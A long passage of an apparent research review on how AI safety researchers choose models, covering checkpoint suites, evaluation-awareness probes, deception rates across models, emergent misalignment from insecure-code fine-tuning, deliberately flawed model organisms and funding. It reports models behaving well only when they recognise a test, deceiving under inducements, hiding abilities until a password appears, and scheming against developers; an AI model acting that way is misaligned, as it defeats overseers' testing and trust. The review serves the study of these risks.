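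The agreement depends on how the study defines learning. When it counted a skill as learned once a model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the correlations dropped substantially. A weak model whose accuracy never passes 10 per cent can reach most of its best score very early without being able to do the task. The fixed threshold is therefore more sensible, but it can also make models look more alike. Tasks that a model never learned are tied for last in its ranking, so two models' rankings agree partly because both models failed to learn the same tasks.

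The models gained skills in a similar order, but passed the threshold for a given skill after different amounts of training. This matters for safety studies that report when a behaviour appears in training. For example, Huang and Cai found that sycophancy rose at different stages in different families. A researcher might therefore expect a sequence of changes to carry over to another developer's model, but should measure the timing again. The results also don't cover every design, since Olmicro, whose layers are mostly recurrent, came out too late for the comparison.

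### After post-training

Pythia's base models differ greatly from commercial assistants. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, examined how pretraining affects what a model can learn afterwards. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo 1B, an early Ai2 model, on several tasks and compared each result with the original checkpoint. Their experiments took about 1,100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,200 at $2 per GPU-hour.

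The tasks fell into two groups. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the base model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the base model's score stayed flat throughout pretraining. Fine-tuned checkpoints scored much higher, and later ones scored higher than earlier ones. Pretraining had taught the model something useful for MNLI that did not show in its answers before fine-tuning.

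A safety researcher who tests base checkpoints for deception and finds no change therefore cannot conclude that pretraining has no effect on deception. A better test would give each checkpoint the same short post-training and compare the resulting assistants. This takes more compute than testing the base models, but far less than repeating pretraining.

Post-training can also remove abilities. Fine-tuning OLMo 1B on classification tasks cut its performance on text-generation tasks by 61 per cent on average, while fine-tuning it on text generation left its classification performance almost unchanged. Like Huang and Cai's results, this is a reason not to generalise from one assistant to another with the same base model.

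Sun and Dredze had the resources to follow only one small model through its checkpoints. They checked some results on Llama 3 8B, but only on its final version, and they did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds or try preference training. *Represented but misread* covers six larger base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from four developers. It found that post-training changes how models turn the information they represent into answers, so finding a concept in a base model with a probe is weak evidence about how the assistant will use it. The Olmo and Apertus checkpoints let the study follow this change stage by stage, but for Gemma and Qwen it could compare only the base and finished models.

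### Safety behaviour in larger and more capable models

Pythia is far less capable than a commercial model. Pythia 12B scores about 25 per cent on MMLU, which is chance level, and it can handle only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words. It cannot read a long email archive, work out that somebody plans to replace it, and then conceal what it does next. Newer small models can do more. Olmicro handles 64,000 tokens, and according to Ai2, even the 275M version scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions.

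Researchers have studied whether safety-related behaviour changes steadily with model size, which would let them study small models and extrapolate to larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary and colleagues examined whether models can tell a safety test from ordinary use, since a model that can might behave well only during tests. They recorded the models' internal activity on 203 pairs of prompts, computed the average difference between test and ordinary prompts, and used this difference as a probe on 400 new prompts.

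They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, where 0.5 is chance. In models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the signal grew with size according to a power law. However, they left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions. The remaining models included five sizes of Gemma but at most two sizes from any other family, so a trend line through them can easily mix the effect of size with differences between developers.

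Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same 203 pairs and 400 prompts with more sizes per family, including Qwen. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt was a test:

| Model | Probe AUROC | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 48% |
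| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 52% |

The signal rose and fell in Qwen and declined with size in Gemma. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC near 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.05. Some of the variation in Qwen may therefore be chance, but Gemma's decline is too large to be. Manek looked for signs that the models had memorised the test and found none. The Llama 1B model had the strongest signal but did no better than guessing when asked, and 40 per cent of its replies were unusable.

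The layer with the clearest signal also varied. It was among the last layers in most of the smaller Qwen and Gemma models, but among the first few in Qwen 14B and 32B. A probe designed for the late layers of a small model could therefore miss the signal in a larger one. These results rule out a universal power law, but they don't show that larger models are worse at recognising tests. Each number measures how well one simple probe separates two sets of prompts, and a more capable model could represent the difference in a way the probe cannot detect.

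Deception has no simple relationship with model size either. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested open models with harmless prompts that gave them no reason to deceive. Larger models tended to score lower for deception, but size explained only about a third of the variation (R² of 0.34 and 0.36 on the paper's two measures). New versions of a model were sometimes more deceptive than their predecessors and sometimes less. The paper suggests that differences in training may be responsible, but this could not be checked because companies do not fully disclose how they train their models.

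Recent commercial models vary just as much. *DecepEval* (2026) compared how often AI agents deceived under neutral conditions and when they had an inducement. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved similarly despite belonging to different capability tiers, but Haiku 4.5 behaved differently. In long tasks, xAI's Grok 4.5 deceived much less than Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 under neutral conditions, but more than both with an inducement. Since a change in incentives can reverse how Grok ranks against those two models, a small model's deception rate is no basis for predicting the rates of commercial models.

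None of these four studies used a checkpoint suite, so none could separate the effect of model size from that of the training recipe. A suite with published training data would make this possible, at least for the signal that a prompt is a test. Manek could measure that signal even in models with a billion parameters or fewer. Olmicro is one candidate, although its larger models were also trained on more text. If the signal still rose with size in one suite and fell in another, researchers would have good reason to look for the cause in the training data.

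### The argument for studying frontier models

Some researchers argue that safety findings must come from frontier models, the most capable ones available, because dangerous behaviour often depends on several abilities together. To sabotage a long project unnoticed, for example, a model has to plan, keep track of what its overseers know and recognise when they are checking. A model that lacks any of these abilities will look safe only because it can't carry out the sabotage, and researchers who study it may learn nothing about the behaviour.

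Extrapolation doesn't solve this problem if abilities appear suddenly. Barez and colleagues argue that a small increase in size or training can bring a new ability, which weakens forecasts from both smaller models and earlier checkpoints. They also warn that two networks can give the same answers by different methods. A small model that flatters its users may do so through a different mechanism than a large one, so a fix for one might not work on the other.

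Some jumps, however, come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it scores p¹⁰. As p rises gradually from 0.80 to 0.95, the score jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported cases but point to others in which continuous measures also change sharply.

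The main reply is that models that behave differently may still learn in similar ways. Pythia models cannot carry out a long deception, but they learn from text by the same kind of weight updates as larger models and form some of the same internal components. Researchers could therefore use small models to study how repeated text affects memorisation, how fine-tuning brings out hidden learning, or whether a probe still works after more training. They can also change the training data and repeat the run, which outsiders cannot do with a commercial model.

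This reply is stronger because a network's internals sometimes change before its behavior does. In small networks trained on arithmetic, researchers have watched a general method form gradually while performance on new problems stayed near chance. But Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical results carry over to language models, and researchers usually identify these early signs only after studying the finished network.

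Fine-tuning small models may also help predict what larger ones can do. According to Barez and colleagues, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a task and found that the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They used this relationship to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without fine-tuning. This helps a developer about to train the next model in a series, but frontier models are trained with far more than four times Pythia's compute.

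Whether the reply succeeds depends on whether dangerous behaviours grow out of the components and habits that small and large models share. The studies of circuits and skill order support a good deal of sharing, but for simple language tasks. The results on test awareness are less encouraging, since even models from one family differed. The answer therefore depends on the safety question:

| Safety question | Where to look first | Reason |
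|---|---|---|
| Will this commercial model help to build a weapon? | That model | The question is about one system |
| Will an agent deceive its overseers during a long task? | Frontier models | Small models lack the necessary abilities |
| Can models recognise a safety test? | Several sizes in at least two suites | The signal exists in small models, but its trend with size varies |
| Which preference data weakened an assistant's refusals? | An open assistant such as Olmo | The behaviour is present and the data are public |
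| Which private passages will a large model repeat? | Smaller models, then the large one | Small models' warnings are reliable, but their silence is not |
| Does a probe keep working as training continues? | A suite, then a larger model | The test needs many checkpoints of one run |
| How does changing the pretraining text alter a bias? | A small suite with repeated runs | The test requires retraining |

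Researchers can sometimes test commercial models directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Jones and colleagues that tests a model on a modest number of queries and estimates how likely its worst responses are across up to a thousand times as many queries. For a company about to release a model, these estimates are more relevant than the behaviour of Pythia, but they don't show which training data made those responses likely.

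For the questions in the table that start with a suite, researchers could test directly whether findings carry over to a larger model. They would study the smaller models, then write down the effect they expect in the larger one, including its size, before testing it. Olmo 3 is suitable because its 7B and 32B models both have assistant versions and published training data. If the prediction was correct, researchers would have good reason to try the same method on a commercial model. If it was wrong, they would learn which part of the finding depended on model size.

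## What safety researchers choose to study, and why

Someone who doubts they can answer a question with a small open model has a scientific reason to choose another. But researchers also think about what will get published, what will get them hired and what they can finish before their funding ends. Asking them is the obvious way to separate these motives, but nobody seems to have published a survey of how safety or interpretability researchers choose their models.

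### The nearest surveys

The closest survey is older and covers a neighbouring field. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 language-processing researchers in July 2021. Reviewers had asked 30.1 per cent of them for experiments they could not afford. In the previous year, 57.4 per cent had lacked the computing power for an experiment important to one of their projects. About a third often or always felt that the field would have valued their work more if they had had more computing power. Three-quarters said they would benefit if developers released small versions of models alongside large ones, and some of the written comments asked for training checkpoints.

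These answers predate Pythia and come from people who chose to respond. A reviewer who asks for an expensive experiment may want more runs or baselines rather than a newer model.

CSET surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and found that computing power was not their main constraint. More of them named talent than computing power as important to a project's success. The two surveys are compatible, since a researcher can lack the GPUs for one experiment and still think good colleagues are harder to find.

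Other surveys had different aims. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) asked language researchers, two-fifths of them doctoral students, how much interpretability work had influenced their field. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise newcomers. For now, researchers' motives have to be inferred from the models they use and what they say about their work.

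### Saving checkpoints while fine-tuning a popular model

Researchers who want to watch a fault develop can make their own checkpoints by fine-tuning an open-weight model and saving copies along the way. Schreiber and Goldstein did this in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad habit starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In the best-known case, the habit is writing insecure code.

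They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 coding examples. Each run took about 40 steps, and they report saving a checkpoint every five steps, although the steps in their results are all multiples of four. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. Since any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, they also trained each model on secure code and calculated

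Δ = score after secure code − score after insecure code

A model counted as misaligned only if Δ was significantly above zero. Two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both of their runs, and three others met it in one.

In the seven affected runs, the models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. At the last checkpoint without significant misalignment, they had learned 93 per cent of the task on average. A developer could therefore avoid most of the harm by stopping early, but would have to test for misalignment during training. Schreiber and Goldstein picked the stopping points afterwards. They had no access to checkpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

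No checkpoint suite could have replaced these models, because the two that were consistently affected have more than 200 billion parameters and the largest Olmo model has 32 billion. But Schreiber and Goldstein's checkpoints begin where the companies' own training ended, so they can't show what in that training made the large models vulnerable.

Other kinds of bad data seem to trigger misalignment more often than insecure code does. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found misaligned answers in 27 to 35 per cent of cases after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. The MATS project on filtering Olmo's training data found a rate of 19 per cent after fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on reckless financial advice. A researcher who wants to trace this vulnerability back through pretraining could therefore start by fine-tuning successive Olmo checkpoints on the same advice.

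### Deliberately flawed models

Safety researchers also build models with a known fault. *Three types of model organism*, a forum post, sorts these models by purpose:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Test a safety method on a problem meant to be harder than the real one | A model that hides an ability until it sees a password |
| Natural | Show that a plausible change to training can cause a fault | A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good to a monitor |
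| Constructed | Learn how a model with a certain property behaves | A model trained to scheme |

The main advantage of deliberately training a fault into a model is that the researcher knows the right answer. If an auditing tool reports that a model has a hidden preference for Italian food, the researcher can check whether it was trained to have one. Researchers have no known answer to check against when a fault arose on its own in Olmo. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) therefore used small datasets to induce four clear faults, including sycophancy, instead of studying naturally occurring misalignment.

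Researchers also have to build some faults because no current model has them. *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot, but I’m somewhat skeptical* argues that future systems will understand their situation much better and may scheme against their developers. For example, testers can sometimes get a model to reveal something by writing the first words of its answer, but this may stop working once models learn to expect it. A researcher can test this now by teaching a model about the trick, but not by searching Pythia's checkpoints.

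Building the fault in can make it unrealistic, however. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that many flawed models give themselves away. They ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after its fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ = average of (activity after fine-tuning − activity before)

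Although the texts had nothing to do with the fault, δ carried information about it. When the researchers translated δ into words for a model trained on risky financial advice, they got "stocks" and "investments". When they added δ to the model's activity and asked it for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 flawed models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent with access to the traces that narrow fine-tuning left in these models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as an agent that could only chat with them, and did over 30 times better on the details. A company's chatbot is trained on far more varied data, which may leave no such traces. A tool that does well on the flawed models could therefore be detecting the narrow training rather than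 the flaw, and might miss a flaw that developed in some other way.

The traces probably come from overfitting, because all the training examples share a theme. When the team removed the traces from a model's activity, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data and better on other text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the fault.

Another weakness, according to *Narrow finetuning is different*, is that narrow training barely constrains what the model does outside its topic. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) comes from a team that had hoped to use flawed models but grew doubtful. Fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, so a model trained to say false things may have learned to do so automatically, without the planning that makes deception dangerous.

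### Improving flawed models with an open training record

*The Model Organism Lottery*, the study that reused Ai2's post-training pipeline, tested how much the method used to build a model organism matters. The team gave small OLMo 2 and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

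The most realistic method was to repeat the preference-training stage of OLMo 2 1B with part of the data altered to favour the quirk. For two of the four inspection techniques, these models were usually the hardest or second hardest to read. Mixing in unrelated data, which had worked for Minder and colleagues, did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons with one technique, the quirk was harder to find in two, easier in two and about as easy in four.

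Only a fully open model allows this kind of test, because the researcher needs the developer's original preference data. But the team also found an easier method that doesn't need that data, which is to train fresh models to imitate the answers of flawed ones. An inspection technique identified the quirk in 41 per cent of cases in the directly trained models, but in only 16 per cent in the models trained by imitation. So researchers have a reasonable alternative even here, where an open record is clearly useful.

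Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that flawed models can also make inspection tools look worse than they are. In 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a tool found the quirk more easily when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). Narrow training had damaged some of the models, and damaged models were harder to read. Yet none of the 11 earlier studies that Wang and colleagues reviewed had fully reported whether its models could still hold a normal conversation. Their remedy is to average the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

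W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(flawed)

A smaller q restores more of the model's normal behaviour but weakens the fault.

These studies build on one another more closely than much of the work on checkpoint suites does. Minder and colleagues tested flawed models that four other groups had designed. *The Model Organism Lottery* followed up on their warning in July 2026, and by October Wang and colleagues had re-examined its models and retrained 80 models from another group. Safety researchers are evidently willing to share models and correct one another, and a known fault may give them a better reason to do so than a set of raw checkpoints does.

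### Four possible incentives

Reviewers and employers may prefer results on current models. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says some researchers feel their work is less relevant if they lack access to the latest models. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, compares three months at the frontier to three years elsewhere. On that view, a paper about a 2023 model would seem very dated.

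Safety researchers often bypass reviewers by posting on preprint servers and forums. Krueger reported in 2023 that those outside universities said they avoided conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write conference papers, or were too busy. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), interpretability researchers get too little reward for showing practical value and have no agreed benchmarks to beat. Reviewers who ask for so little proof of usefulness seem unlikely to insist on the latest model, although a familiar name might still impress them more. Somebody could test this by sending reviewers two versions of an abstract that differ only in whether the model is Pythia or Qwen.

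Short fellowships may favour quick experiments. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer, so newcomers on fixed-term placements probably do a growing share of safety research. Their timetable suits fine-tuning a popular model for 40 steps, but not repeating part of pretraining.

However, fellows have done some of the most demanding work on these questions. *The Model Organism Lottery* came out of a single round of the LASR Labs programme in London, where its team trained 61 flawed models and 96 imitators. Minder and colleagues did their study in a MATS extension, and another MATS team ran the filtering experiments on Olmo. These cases are exceptional because one team had an additional grant and another had extra time. A bigger problem for this explanation is that the simplest checkpoint studies are quick. Running a test on 20 checkpoints of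 Pythia 6.9B takes about an hour and a half of GPU time, so a short deadline should discourage retraining models but not testing existing checkpoints.

Company staff may study private checkpoints that they cannot share. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, says in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that even companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely provide intermediate checkpoints. Publication rules could also discourage staff from pursuing some projects. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review process influenced which projects people were willing to start. If the best-equipped researchers study how faults develop but keep the results private, outsiders can't build on their work.

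Nobody outside the companies can tell how much research they do on private checkpoints. According to Transformer, access varies within companies too, and some employees report having little more than academics do. Staff who can't publish a result from a private model can still repeat the analysis on Pythia and publish that, so secrecy could increase the use of open suites. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, used Olmo's data to investigate a fault in Gemini. Private checkpoints also can't explain what university researchers choose to study, because those researchers don't have any.

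People who build or maintain a suite may get less credit than those who publish findings from it. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 59 per cent of respondents wanted conferences to mark papers that release a model, and 51 per cent wanted reviewers to reward such papers, which suggests that many researchers thought the existing rewards were too small. When a 2022 conference offered badges for good practice, it awarded 98 for sharing a trained model and 20 for results that others could reproduce.

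People's support for a new reward is weak evidence that not having it changed what anyone did. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open projects. The developers' motives included open science, wider access to AI and better coverage of their own languages. People with these motives may build checkpoint suites even if they get little academic credit for it.

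Lack of credit could still discourage maintenance. Linåker and colleagues cite studies of Hugging Face in which users gather around a new model, soon move on to the next, and tend to ask for help or documentation instead of contributing improvements. This behavior might explain why errors in a suite's files go unnoticed for years, but not why a researcher who needs checkpoints would ignore existing ones.

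### The argument for studying training

Saphra made the case for using training checkpoints in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article in The Gradient. The title is her name for explaining a trained model without asking how it developed. In biology, explanations that ignore evolutionary history can be badly wrong. A tailbone makes little sense to someone who doesn't know that our ancestors had tails, and a network may likewise contain parts that mattered early in training and now do nothing.

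Saphra gives an example from image recognition, where some artificial neurons respond strongly to a single kind of object, such as cats. She told Quanta Magazine that when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the network did not need them. Researchers could not have learned this by switching off a neuron in the finished network, because by then other parts may depend on it.

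Training can also provide evidence that a structure is responsible for an ability, since the two should appear together if it is. In one type of language model, Saphra and her colleagues saw an internal structure form just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar.

Her own research shows how studying only the finished model can mislead. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, some of which handled new data better. The runs in the worse clusters might have been stuck there, or they might just have been slower and would eventually catch up. Several checkpoints from each run showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, although some others moved to a better one.

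Saphra advises repeating any analysis of a trained model on several intermediate checkpoints, and says there is "very little overhead to an experiment like this". Proving a cause still requires an intervention, and some simple claims about a finished model don't require its training history, so she doesn't claim that this method answers everything.

Later experiments partly support her. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examined whether models learn language better after training on artificial sequences. On a grammar test, 6 of 12 comparisons changed direction depending on whether the team used the last checkpoint or an average of several. In one, a gain of 2.93 points became a loss of 0.28. None of the 12 changed direction on broader tasks, so relying on a single checkpoint is riskier for some measurements than for others. Later checkpoints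 are also not always better. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared two selected checkpoints of Olmo 3 32B, and the one from 4.5 trillion tokens generalised better than the one from 4.9 trillion.

### Developmental interpretability

Researchers in developmental interpretability go further than Saphra. They expect networks to acquire structure in distinct stages, separated by fairly sudden changes, and try to detect and explain each change.

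The idea draws on singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In this theory, a learner that has seen n examples favours the type of solution with the lowest value of

F = nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that a simple solution has L = 0.50 and λ = 10, while a more complex one has L = 0.49 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples, F is about 569 for the simple solution and 697 for the complex one, so the learner prefers the simple one. With 100,000 examples, the complex solution wins, at about 49,345 to 50,115. The preference switches at around 20,000 examples, even though the amount of data grows smoothly.

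The theory describes an idealised statistical learner, which ordinary training only resembles. Researchers therefore need closely spaced checkpoints to test whether language models change as the theory predicts, so a suite like Pythia is more valuable to them than to most other safety researchers.

*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* argues that a deceptive model might end up with a structure that hides its dangerous behaviour even from someone who can inspect all its weights. An earlier checkpoint might still reveal how the behaviour formed. This assumes the behaviour was easier to recognise before it was fully formed, which may not be true of deception.

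### Why few people took the advice

Some researchers disagree with Saphra about the order of work. Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the field's core task is to understand a single checkpoint. In his own work on small networks that learn arithmetic, he first worked out what the finished network did, which then let him explain how it developed during training. If he is right, researchers who can't yet explain a finished model would gain little from 153 earlier checkpoints of it.

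Saphra's estimate of the resources needed is accurate for a model that already has checkpoints. In 2023 she recommended Pythia, MultiBERTs and Mistral (Stanford's GPT-2 runs, not the French company's models). None of them is a chatbot, so someone studying why assistants refuse requests or flatter users could not follow the advice without switching to a model that doesn't do these things in the same way. Researchers who used Llama or Qwen had no pretraining checkpoints to load.

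The timing supports this explanation. Safety studies of training records multiplied in 2026, after Ai2 released assistants with a separate model for each stage of post-training. Reviewers, fellowships and company secrecy had probably changed little by then. Better coding agents may also have contributed.

Training dynamics was also unfashionable. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that she chose the subject as a doctoral student because almost nobody else was interested. She had developed an illness that left her unable to type, so she knew she would lose any race to publish. The subject has since become more established. A course from the Bau Lab, for example, teaches students to track circuits across training checkpoints.

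### Bad incentives and sound judgement

An incentive is harmful here only if it leads researchers away from a model that would have answered their question better. Evidence that they prefer large or recent models is not enough to show this, because those models are often the right choice.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team explains its change of direction with the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed remarkably well behaved in safety tests, but it was recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for recognising tests, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Studying this problem required a model that recognised tests well enough to distort the results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes a general move towards problems that researchers can test on today's models. The reasons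 for this move are scientific, but it draws attention away from Pythia.

Other choices are harder to defend on these grounds:

| Question | Models that researchers used | Could an open suite have served? |
|---|---|---|
| When does training on insecure code cause broad misalignment? | Open-weight models of up to 671B | No, because only the largest models showed it consistently |
| Is a model behaving well because it recognises a test? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No, because the effect had to be strong |
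| Can an inspection tool find a hidden quirk? | Flawed models built on Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Yes, as the starting model, as *The Model Organism Lottery* showed with OLMo 2 |
| Does a training method strengthen or weaken sycophancy? | Models made sycophantic on purpose | Partly, because Olmo's assistants are sycophantic already, but the fault would be harder to control |

In the last two cases, researchers may have chosen the other models out of habit. Qwen is by far the most common starting point for fine-tuned models, so a newcomer will find more example code and more earlier results to compare with. That is a reasonable way to choose between two models that suit a question equally well. But someone who builds a flawed model on Qwen cannot add the flaw to the developer's original training data, and may not realise this until a reviewer asks whether the flaw is realistic.

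## What funders have paid for

A funder who wanted more safety research on training records could pay developers to build better checkpoint suites, give outsiders computing time or easier access to models' internals, hire people to maintain the files, or support the research itself. Grant records and calls for proposals show which of these each programme funds. In a few cases, public accounts also show how much of the promised money the recipient had spent.

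### The $152 million for Ai2's open models

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) promised $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million for a five-year project at Ai2 called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Nvidia's share consists of technology, resources and expertise, according to CPS-VO's notice *NSF & NVIDIA Partner to Develop Fully Open AI Models*, so the $152 million total isn't all cash. GeekWire reported in *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* that the award also gave Ai2 a source of support beyond the estate of its founder, Paul Allen.

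NSF said it made the award because universities could no longer afford to create and study powerful models, which limited the topics academics could explore. The money comes from a programme for infrastructure that is too expensive for an ordinary grant but smaller than a national facility. The first planned uses are discovering new materials, predicting protein function and addressing weaknesses in current language models. Safety research could fit under the last use, but the project mainly aims to help scientists in other fields use AI.

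The abstract in NSF's award record for *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* promises "well-documented, up-to-date, open models", along with software for scientific work and training for early-career researchers. Some of the money should therefore go towards documentation and newer versions of the models.

A small part of the funding also goes towards building a community of users. Ai2 (2025) shares the project with researchers at the universities of Washington, New Hampshire, New Mexico and Hawai'i at Hilo. According to the University of New Hampshire's *UNH Researcher Joins $152M Project to Advance AI for Scientific Research*, computer scientist Samuel Carton received more than $500,000, about 0.3 per cent of the $152 million, partly to help manage a group of scientists who use the models and to bring their feedback into the design of the interfaces. The money also supports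 Carton's research on new materials.

Large awards take time to spend. NSF had obligated, or formally committed, $18.1 million of its $75 million by November 2025. ProcurementExpress' *Audit 407615* (2026), which lists Ai2's accounts for federal money, puts its 2025 spending from all agencies at $2.33 million. Only $14,740 of that was under the programme number that HigherGov's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure for Accelerating Science* (2025) gives for the OMAI award. Ai2 may have entered some OMAI spending under another NSF number, but its total spending from NSF that year was only about $1.3 million.

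Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists Olmo 3, from November 2025, among the project's products. NSF's cash can't have paid for much of that model, though an audit of federal money would not show Nvidia's contribution. The page also lists a post-training recipe from July 2025, a month before the award, so a funder's list of products is poor evidence of what the funding caused.

### The computing cluster

Ai2's *Open by design* announced on May 7, 2026 that a computing cluster for the project was running. The cluster uses Nvidia's B300 systems, and the company Cirrascale helps manage it. Ai2 intends it for large training runs as well as smaller experiments on language models, models that handle images and models for science.

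Ai2 argues that computing power is worth more when the developer publishes everything it produces, including experiments and intermediate results, because other laboratories can then adapt the checkpoints and avoid repeating expensive tests. It estimates that exploratory work accounts for up to 82 per cent of the effort in some training projects. At that share, each GPU-hour spent on the final model comes with about 4.6 GPU-hours of experiments (0.82 / 0.18), and outsiders would never see most of that work if the developer published only the final weights.

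This is a good argument for releasing the whole training record, but doing so saves effort only if other people want the same experiments, find them and trust them. Ai2 gives the share of effort that goes into exploration but doesn't estimate how much of that work others have reused.

Ai2's announcement that the cluster was running lists early results from the project. They include research on search agents and three models: Molmo 2, which analyses video; MolmoPoint, which identifies objects in images; and Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose design needs less training data. Ai2 released all three between December 2025 and March 2026, before the announcement. The announcement also quotes Yuan He, who used Olmo at Oxford to study how the frequency of names in pretraining text makes models treat equivalent facts differently. That study needed an open training record, but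 it relied on earlier Olmo releases, which earlier funding had paid for.

### Paying for access

Other programmes help researchers use models that already exist. In 2024 NSF awarded $9 million to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which David Bau leads. Many universities cannot run models with more than 100 billion parameters. NDIF runs models of this size on shared GPUs, and researchers can send it code that reads or changes a model's internal activity while the model is running.

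HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models* describes an NSF award that funds a shared computing service, an open-source software library, and a national training programme developed with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NSF had obligated $6.2 million by August 2025, up from $1.6 million at the start, and the award runs until April 2028. The description mentions safety among the subjects researchers might study.

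NDIF's founders planned it for the largest finished models, but the service has since become more useful for checkpoint research. In September 2025, NDIF (2025) invited people "interested in studying model checkpoints" to try a system that loads models on request. NDIF now offers this service for checkpoints, according to its home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. Loading on request helps with suites because a shared server can keep a few popular models in memory, but not 154 versions of each.

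NDIF probably helps checkpoint users most when the models are fairly large. Many university GPUs can handle a Pythia 12B checkpoint, but the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo checkpoint take up about 64 gigabytes, and analysing its internal activity needs more memory. NDIF could therefore make Olmo's larger assistants practical for groups that would otherwise work only on the small ones, though it can't help anyone resume pretraining.

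NDIF counts more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations. These totals suggest wide use, although citations can overstate it, and neither number measures how many people have loaded an intermediate checkpoint. The four models on NDIF's home page are all finished models, including a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. NDIF could count intermediate checkpoint users from its request logs, since users must specify which version of a model to load.

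NSF has also paid for general access to computing. In January 2024 it opened the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) with other federal agencies and private partners, who contributed computing time, data and models. Applicants choose their own subjects, so a safety researcher could request enough computing time to resume a Pythia run with altered data, but would compete with applicants studying subjects such as medicine or the weather.

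### Calls for safety research

Safety funders mostly pay for the research itself. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Neither checkpoints nor training dynamics appears in any of the 21 headings. The closest area is the theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution rather than another when both fit the data. Several other areas, such as hidden triggers and models that only pretend to be aligned, are easier to study in deliberately flawed models than in Pythia.

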